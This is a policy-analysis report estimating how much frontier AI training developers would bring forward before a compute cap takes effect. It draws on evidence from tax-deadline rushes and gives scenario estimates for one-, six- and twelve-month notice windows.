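Diverting chips from customers to training would be very expensive. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Serving customers used less than a third of its $8.9 billion of compute, or under $3 billion, so customers brought in more than $5 for every dollar of compute they used. Renting extra chips would be cheaper than cutting customers off unless the rental price rose more than fivefold.

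*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, turning all customers away for six months to free compute for training would lose the company more than $33 billion in revenue. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it could probably survive this, but many customers might move to a rival for good. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that customers can leave at any time, and the company would still have to pay for the compute it has committed to.

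A developer may also not control some of the chips that serve its customers, and so may be unable to switch them to training. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud services, which Epoch AI estimates use roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute.

Developers can rent more chips quickly if someone else has them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025, and that the five largest frontier developers probably used less than half of them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its rival xAI, and part of another. Colossus 1 alone has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

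Extra chips cost more at short notice. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to TMTPost (2026), a Chinese business news site. This included $5 billion of short-term commitments priced well above its multi-year contracts. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% earlier in the year.

Developers can't all get more chips at once by outbidding each other. As in House and Shapiro's theory about equipment subsidies, a rush to buy raises costs until buyers stop ordering. The owners of the chips may also want them for their own training. Anthropic warns in its filing that its cloud suppliers, which also compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

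New chips take longer to bring into use. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install hardware after delivery, though by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. A developer could therefore use chips that suppliers were about to deliver anyway, but could not plan and build a large data centre within a six-month window.

### Chips in different places

Chips used for the same training run have to keep exchanging results, so they need very fast connections and work best on the same site. A developer's chips are usually in many places. OpenAI, for example, rents them from several cloud companies. Anthropic uses chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon, which need different software. It has built a system that assigns work to different types of chip, but Forlini reports that this took years of investment.

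Epoch AI estimates that about 470,000 of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100-equivalents were on a single Amazon campus in Indiana at the end of 2025. At 30% utilization, that campus alone could perform about 2×10^27 FLOP in six months, enough to complete a training run above any of the proposed caps.

Distance between sites limits the size of the largest run more than the total amount of training, because a company can do separate runs at different sites. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across scattered chips than the first phase of training, since many copies of a model can attempt tasks separately. The limit on one run is also rising. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

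### Training before the design is ready

Companies spend most of their research compute on working out what to put into a final training run. They test new designs at small scale, generate and filter data, and train models they never release. If a company moved all its research chips to final runs on the day a government announced a cap, it would have to use whatever design it already had.

Small tests can also mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some improvements help little or even do harm in small runs but become valuable in large ones. In an invented example, one design is 1.1 times as efficient as another in a run of 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A company that tested it only at the smaller size might reject it. Scaling up a different design too quickly could waste months of computing.

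A more cautious company might spend the first two months of a six-month window on experiments as usual, then use all its research chips for final runs in the remaining four. In the OpenAI example, final training would then be seven times the normal amount instead of ten.

Stopping experiments also slows later progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to:

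labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

By this formula, halving the compute available for experiments slows progress by 27%, and cutting it by 90% slows progress by 65%, though the exponents are rough guesses. The lost progress would still matter after a cap took effect, because developers would then depend on better methods to improve models of a permitted size.

### When to start the last run

A run that has to finish before the cap must start early enough, but starting too early has a cost. The developer commits to the chips and methods it has at the start, while a rival that begins later can use better ones. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are therefore not worthwhile. This formula reproduces its result:

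longest worthwhile run in years = 1 / (ln a + ln h)

Here a and h are the factors by which algorithms and hardware performance per dollar improve each year. Epoch AI's central figures are 3 for a and 1.35 for h, which give a limit of 8.6 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms improve faster, about sixfold a year, which shortens the limit to 5.7 months.

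A developer with a year's notice would therefore get the best single model by starting its last run about halfway through the window. It could use the first half for experiments or to train other models. Doubling the notice from six months to a year would let a developer complete more training in total, but would add much less to the size of its best run.

A training run would have to be finished by the deadline, whereas the American solar farms only had to be started by then. The developer would want some time to spare, because hardware fails and runs sometimes have to restart.

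Moving a planned run forward also means using less efficient algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, it improves about 2.4 times (the square root of six) in six months. A run of 10^27 FLOP in June would then produce a model about as good as one trained with 4×10^26 FLOP in December. At Epoch AI's figure of threefold a year, the six-month improvement is 1.7 times. A developer that trains six months early therefore needs about twice the compute to get the model it had planned, so part of the tenfold increase would only make up for the less efficient algorithms.

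The benefit of a rushed run would also fade, whereas a shareholder who sold at the 20% rate in 1986 kept the full tax saving. Suppose a company trains a model with ten times as much compute as a new cap allows. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, a run at the cap could match that model after about 15 months. At threefold a year, it would take about 25 months. The cap might slow this progress, since companies could no longer test ideas in the largest runs, and the rushed model would then keep its lead for longer.

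### Stockpiling data and chips

Companies can also prepare for a cap by building up things they will need later, such as data. A strong model can write solutions to millions of problems, and the company can keep the best ones and train another model on them years later. Data takes up little room and can be reused, unlike the detergent that Japanese families bought before the sales tax rise.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's published methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times as compute-efficient over the period, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. Their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, and they did not test data from a company's private stockpile, so the gains from stockpiling data could be quite different.

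Whether companies would have a reason to stockpile data depends on what the rule covers. If it limits only training runs, they can keep generating data after it takes effect, and they would have more chips for it because the largest runs would have stopped. They would therefore do better to use their chips for training before the deadline.

A broader pause would reverse this. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a temporary pause in which companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers. They could not generate data for themselves during the pause, so they would have a strong reason to do it beforehand. The proposal lists this as one of its biggest pitfalls.

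A limit on training compute could also miss much of the work that goes into a model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that the first phase of training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now also use a lot of compute to generate data and to train models on the output of stronger ones, and rules often do not count it. A developer could therefore move some of its compute out of the regulated run instead of moving the run earlier.

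Companies have rushed to buy AI chips before an expected rule. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China, and Nvidia began selling versions with slower connections that met the limits. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared stricter controls. About $1 billion of the order was due that year and the rest in 2024. The United States extended its controls to the slower versions in October 2023, before most of the order was due.

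The Chinese companies could decide to buy within days, but they still had to wait for Nvidia to make and deliver the chips. A developer that ordered chips to beat a training cap would face the same delay and gain less from a late delivery. A chip can be useful for years if it arrives before an export ban, but in the last week before a training cap it can contribute only a week of work to a run above the limit.

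## How far the tax evidence carries over to AI training

The table lists eight of the policy changes described so far. "Paper" means people only had to change the date of a sale or payment. "Production" means someone also had to make, deliver or install something.

| Case | Change | Window | Months of normal activity moved | Share reversed | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US capital gains, 1986 | 20% to 28% | 3 months from the final vote | 7 to 10 | 15% to 74% in a year | Paper |
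| US dividends, 2012 | 15% to 23.8% | 8 weeks from the election | Under 0.5 | A quarter in a month | Paper |
| US top 1% incomes, 2012 | Several rates rose | 8 weeks from the election | 1 to 2 | Unclear | Paper |
| Top British incomes, 2009–10 | 40% to 50% | Almost a year | 1 to 2 | 45% to 70% in a year | Mostly paper |
| Dividends within that group | 32.5% to 42.5% | Almost a year | Over 9 | About two-thirds in a year | Paper |
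| British capital gains, 2024–25 | 20% to 24% | Rumour only, for most sellers | 7 to 10, including other causes | Not yet known | Mostly paper |
| Danish pay, 2009 | 63% to 56% | 7 months | 0.09, delayed | Nearly all in a month | Paper |
| Japanese household spending, 1997 | 3% to 5% | Over 3 months | 0.13 | Most in a few months | Production |
| US electric cars, 2025 | Loss of up to $7,500 | Under 3 months | 0.9 to 1.2 | Just under two-thirds in six months | Production |
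| US long-lived equipment, 2002–04 | 4.8% off the cost | 33 months | 8 to 18 | No clear slump | Production |

Only four of these shifts reached seven months. In three of them, people sold assets or paid out profits that had built up over years. The fourth, in American equipment, involved real production, but firms had 33 months to do it. Paper transactions do not always shift in large amounts. Danish employees moved less than anyone else in the table, partly because wages come from current work, so they had no stock of past pay to draw on.

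Eight policy changes in four countries are too few to establish a pattern, and researchers studied many of them because a rush was already visible. The equipment case is the closest to AI training because it alone combines production with a long window, but the range around its estimate is very wide.

How far activity rose above normal during a rush is also a useful comparison, because it depends less on the length of the window. In December 1986, gains on shares were nearly seven times those of a year earlier. American electric car sales were 1.3 to 1.4 times normal in the quarter before the credit ended, and purchases of the most favoured equipment were about 1.3 to 1.7 times normal. An AI developer that moved all its research chips to final training runs could raise final training to about ten times normal.

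Using the tax evidence to predict a rush of AI training before a compute cap assumes that developers could act early as easily as taxpayers, would gain at least as much from doing so, and would take the deadline as seriously.

### Why developers might move less than taxpayers

Shares can be sold in a day, but a large training run takes months. Epoch AI estimates that one large OpenAI run took between 90 and 165 days. Companies paid 92% of the extra US dividends of 2012 in December, but a developer could not wait until the last month to start a run that long. It would have to commit its chips while the cap was still uncertain.

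However, a developer that trains for a cap that never comes still has a model it can use or sell, whereas someone who sold shares in December 2010 to avoid a tax rise that never came had paid tax early for nothing. Smaller runs also take only days. Training time is therefore a serious obstacle if developers have a month before the cap takes effect, but much less of one if they have a year.

Another reason for caution is that most of the largest shifts were paper transactions, whereas training uses chips, electricity and engineers' time. But the chips are already running, and developers could move them from experiments to a final run, much as British owner-directors could pay out at short notice the profits they had kept in their companies. Moving the chips would mean giving up the research they would have produced, though, while the profits would mostly have sat idle. It seems reasonable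 to expect a larger response than in the production cases, but a smaller one than if chips were the only constraint.

Rushing may also produce a poor model. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because scaling up its newer methods would have taken more time, and competitors were pressing it to release something. But OpenAI could do a larger run later, and Epoch AI expected it to do so for its next flagship model. A developer that chose a smaller run before a cap would lose the chance to do a larger one, so it might accept more waste and more risk of failure to finish the larger run in time.

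### A ban as the limit of a tax

A tax increase makes acting later more expensive, while a cap forbids it. The break-even formula shows how the incentive to act early changes as a tax increase gets closer to a ban. If the current rate on gains is 20% and investments grow at 7% a year, selling early is worthwhile for anyone who would otherwise have sold within the following times.

| Future tax rate | Kept from each dollar of gain | Break-even R | Years |
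|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 72 cents | 1.56 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 50 cents | 4 | 20 |
| 80% | 20 cents | 16 | 41 |
| 99% | 1 cent | 396 | 88 |
| 100% | Nothing | No limit | No limit |

Even at tax rates well below 100%, almost everyone who ever plans to sell would do better to sell before the increase. How much they sell early therefore depends almost entirely on how much they can sell in time. Similarly, the amount of AI training before a compute cap would depend more on how many chips a developer has than on its willingness to use them.

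It also means the elasticities from the tax studies are no use here. Saez's calculation, for example, uses the logarithm of the share people keep after tax. When that share falls to zero, the change in its logarithm is infinite, and so is the predicted response.

Even a small chance of a ban can be a strong incentive to act early. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the government will take all of any future gain, and a 90% chance that the rate will stay at 20%. The expected rate is 28%, the same rate that people knew was coming when they rushed to sell in 1986. A shareholder could wait to see which outcome was more likely before selling, but a developer planning a five-month run might not have time to wait.

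A cap on training takes away much less than a 100% tax would, which weakens this argument. On the figures given earlier, better methods would let a permitted run match one ten times its size after about 15 to 25 months. If so, the cap delays a given level of ability by a year or two, which makes it more like a heavy tax than a total ban.

That reply depends on research continuing. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, because they estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. They also worry about sudden jumps like the transformer, a model design that alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Under their agreement, larger permitted runs could use only methods from an approved list. If these restrictions worked, smaller models would catch up slowly or never, and a model finished before the deadline could keep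 its advantage for as long as the agreement lasted. Stricter limits on research would therefore give developers more to gain from training early.

### Competition between developers

The tax cases may understate how much training AI developers would move ahead of a cap, because none of them involves much competitive pressure. One investor's early sale of shares doesn't hurt another, except perhaps by lowering the share price. AI developers compete directly, and a cap might fix their positions for years. If one developer rushed a large training run, its rivals would have to do the same or risk having a weaker model for as long as the cap lasted.

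Countries could reason the same way. AI Futures Project estimates that American developers are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. A Chinese developer with a year's notice of a joint cap would have a clear reason to spend that year trying to catch up.

Competition also gives developers a reason to agree on restraint. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for developers to adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first phase of training. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan was eager to collaborate and responded by publishing Anthropic's figures.

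Such promises would be hardest to keep just before a cap, when a developer that broke one could gain a lasting lead. A limit based on pretraining loss would also not cover reinforcement learning, so a developer could stop pretraining at the limit and use its remaining compute for later training. Competition seems more likely to increase a rush to train before the cap than to prevent it, unless outsiders can check what each developer is doing.

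### A few companies and an uncertain treaty

The tax estimates are averages over thousands or millions of people, many of whom did nothing, sometimes because they did not know they could save tax. Every large AI developer would know about a compute cap. Epoch AI estimates that five developers were using a total of about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 28% of that, so a single decision by its managers could change the total more than an average would predict.

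The British owner-directors are probably a better guide to AI developers than the average taxpayer is, because they were well informed and controlled the timing of their dividends. They brought forward more than nine months' worth. But there were many of them, so one unusual person could not change the result, whereas one unusual developer out of five could. A range of outcomes is therefore more useful than a single forecast.

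Governments and the public would also be watching, and they could easily see final training jump from a tenth of research compute to nearly all of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists figures the company proposes to share, including how it divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company and monitor these figures.

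Seeing a rush does not stop it, though. Newspapers covered the special dividends of 2012, and companies still paid them because they were legal. To prevent a training rush, a government would need a rule for the period between the cap's announcement and its start. It could copy Britain's 2009 pension rules and let each developer continue its normal pattern of training, plus a small allowance.

A government acting alone could also keep the window very short. AI Futures Project thinks the United States could order its companies to pause without needing much time to set up the rule. An agreement with China would take longer, because at least two governments would have to accept the terms and find ways to verify each other's compliance.

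Scher and colleagues' draft gives countries 120 days after the agreement takes effect to list their chips and gather them in monitored facilities. Governments could probably find the largest data centres within days or weeks, but Koopmanschap and Barten find that detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. At 30% utilization, 10,000 of these chips could perform 3×10^25 FLOP in 120 days, which would exceed a cap of 10^24 or 10^25 but fall far short of 10^27. A developer prepared to cheat under a low cap would therefore have less reason to rush training before the cap took effect.

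Developers may doubt that a cap will ever take effect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist today. Doubt mattered for American dividends, since far fewer companies brought forward their regular payments in 2010 than in 2012. But many British investors sold before the 2024 Budget on rumour alone. Doubt should shrink a training rush most when developers have to give up valuable research to take part.

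After an ordinary tax rise, researchers look for a drop in activity to see how much of the earlier rush was retiming. That wouldn't work for a cap, because all training above the limit should stop whether or not developers had brought any of it forward. If the cap was temporary, the more informative change might come when it was lifted. AI Futures Project warns that a long pause could leave a large stock of chips that developers would suddenly turn back to building better models.

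### What developers could do with earlier models

The reward for finishing early depends on how the rule treats models that already exist.

| Rule for models trained before the cap | What the developer has to finish in time | Reward for rushing |
|---|---|---|
| Use them and train them further without limit | The first phase of training | Very large |
| Use them, but train them very little | The whole model | Large |
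| Stop using any model above the cap | Nothing | None |

If a cap allowed unlimited further training of models started before it took effect, it would resemble the American solar deadline, which developers could meet by starting construction. An AI company could put all its effort into the first phase of training, stop on the last day before the cap with a half-finished model, and complete it afterwards.

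Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would largely prevent this. OpenAI's research chips at the end of 2025 could together have done that much in about six minutes. Inspectors from both the United States and China would also have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP, so a developer could not count on permission for a long series of small runs.

Suppose a developer has six months' notice and needs two months for reinforcement learning and other later training. Under this draft, the first phase of training can last only four months. If the rules allowed the later training to take place after the deadline, the first phase could last all six months and use 50% more compute.

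Forbidding the use of earlier models would completely remove the incentive to train early, much as backdating a tax rise does. But Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published many of these for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies. A government could more easily restrict models that only their developers hold, but it would then have to monitor use as well as training.

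Some rules would reward early training even without a cap. AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. A company that expected this rule would want to finish training its next model as soon as possible to start the nine-month wait.

### Scenarios for one, six and twelve months

There seems to be no published estimate of how much training developers would bring forward before a cap. The scenarios here are this report's own, and their accuracy depends on their assumptions. They describe one developer of about OpenAI's size that hears of a cap at the end of 2026.

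In all three scenarios, the developer starts with 7 million H100-equivalents, four times Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI a year earlier, and runs them at 30% utilization. Half of the chips keep serving customers. The developer uses the other half for research, normally with a tenth of that half on final training runs. It is allowed to keep its finished models but can do almost no further training on them.

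Assuming that a developer's number of chips continues to quadruple each year may overstate its growth. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic but only threefold at OpenAI. Each dollar also buys more computing every year, which is why OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in 2025 while its power supply only tripled. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in total AI computing capacity at 2.6 times a year, so a developer could keep quadrupling only by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

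The scenarios differ in how much the developer rearranges and how soon.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training during the rush, compared with normal | 1.5 times | 4 times | 10 times |
| Share of research chips on final runs | 15% | 40% | 100% |
| Part of the window that passes before the rush begins | Half | A third | None |

The low scenario assumes that training responds like activity in the production cases, which rose to between 1.3 and 1.7 times normal. The high scenario assumes that training uses every research chip from the first day. The middle scenario is roughly the geometric mean of the other two, and we have no better justification for it. It uses the same delay as the cautious company described earlier.

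Normal training would also be growing, so the best comparison is how far ahead of schedule the developer would be at the deadline:

months ahead = 8.66 × ln(1 + F / 8.66) − length of the window

Here F is all the final training done in the window, measured in months of training at the starting rate, and 8.66 is 12 / ln 4, from the fourfold annual growth. In the high scenario with six months' notice, F is 86.6. The developer would finish those six months with as much final training done as it would normally do in 20.8 months, so it would be 14.8 months ahead.

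| Months of normal training brought forward | 1-month window | 6-month window | 12-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Middle | 1.7 | 6.5 | 8.9 |
| High | 5.9 | 14.8 | 17.7 |

These results cover about the same range as the tax cases, but this match is not evidence that they are right, because the low scenario is based on the tax record and the others mainly on the number of chips. The high figure for a one-month window is particularly doubtful, since a large run usually takes longer than a month. The high figure for a twelve-month window would require the developer to give up experiments for the whole year.

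The share of chips moved matters most. If the developer in the middle scenario only doubled its final training, a six-month window would put it 2.7 months ahead. If it increased final training sevenfold, it would be about 10 months ahead. The growth rate matters less, unless growth stops. In the middle scenario, a six-month window puts the developer 7.1 months ahead with threefold growth and 12 months ahead with no growth.

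### Comparing the scenarios with the proposed caps

The same assumptions give the total amount of final training that the developer could do before the deadline.

| Final training in the window, in FLOP | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rush | 2.9×10^26 | 2.4×10^27 | 7.1×10^27 |
| Low | 3.6×10^26 | 3.1×10^27 | 9.4×10^27 |
| Middle | 8.8×10^26 | 7.6×10^27 | 2.4×10^28 |
| High | 2.9×10^27 | 2.4×10^28 | 7.1×10^28 |

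With a cap of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, the developer would not need to rush, because the compute it normally uses for final training in one month would be enough for 290 runs of 10^24 FLOP or 29 runs of 10^25 FLOP.

With a cap of 10^27, the length of the window matters much more. In one month, the developer could not complete a run of that size in the low or middle scenario, even if it put all its final training into one model. In six months, it could complete two such runs without any rush, three in the low scenario, seven in the middle and 23 in the high. Shortening the notice from six months to one would therefore do more to prevent such models than reducing the rush from the middle scenario to the low one.

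The number of months brought forward is also too high for a cap of 10^27, because much of a developer's normal training would remain legal. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a tenth of that amount, so Anthropic would rush only the larger models that the cap would forbid.

Lower thresholds would affect far more models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers' models start at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. This threshold would trigger oversight rather than a ban. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals and the change would bring more of its own models under regulation. Under a ban at the same level, an efficient developer could build a better model within the limit, so it would have somewhat less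 to gain from rushing to train before the ban.

The totals depend on the developer being able to divide its chips between runs as it likes. Completing a single run of 10^27 FLOP in one month would take about 1.3 million H100-equivalents working together, nearly three times as many as Anthropic had at its Indiana campus at the end of 2025. That campus alone could complete the run within six months.
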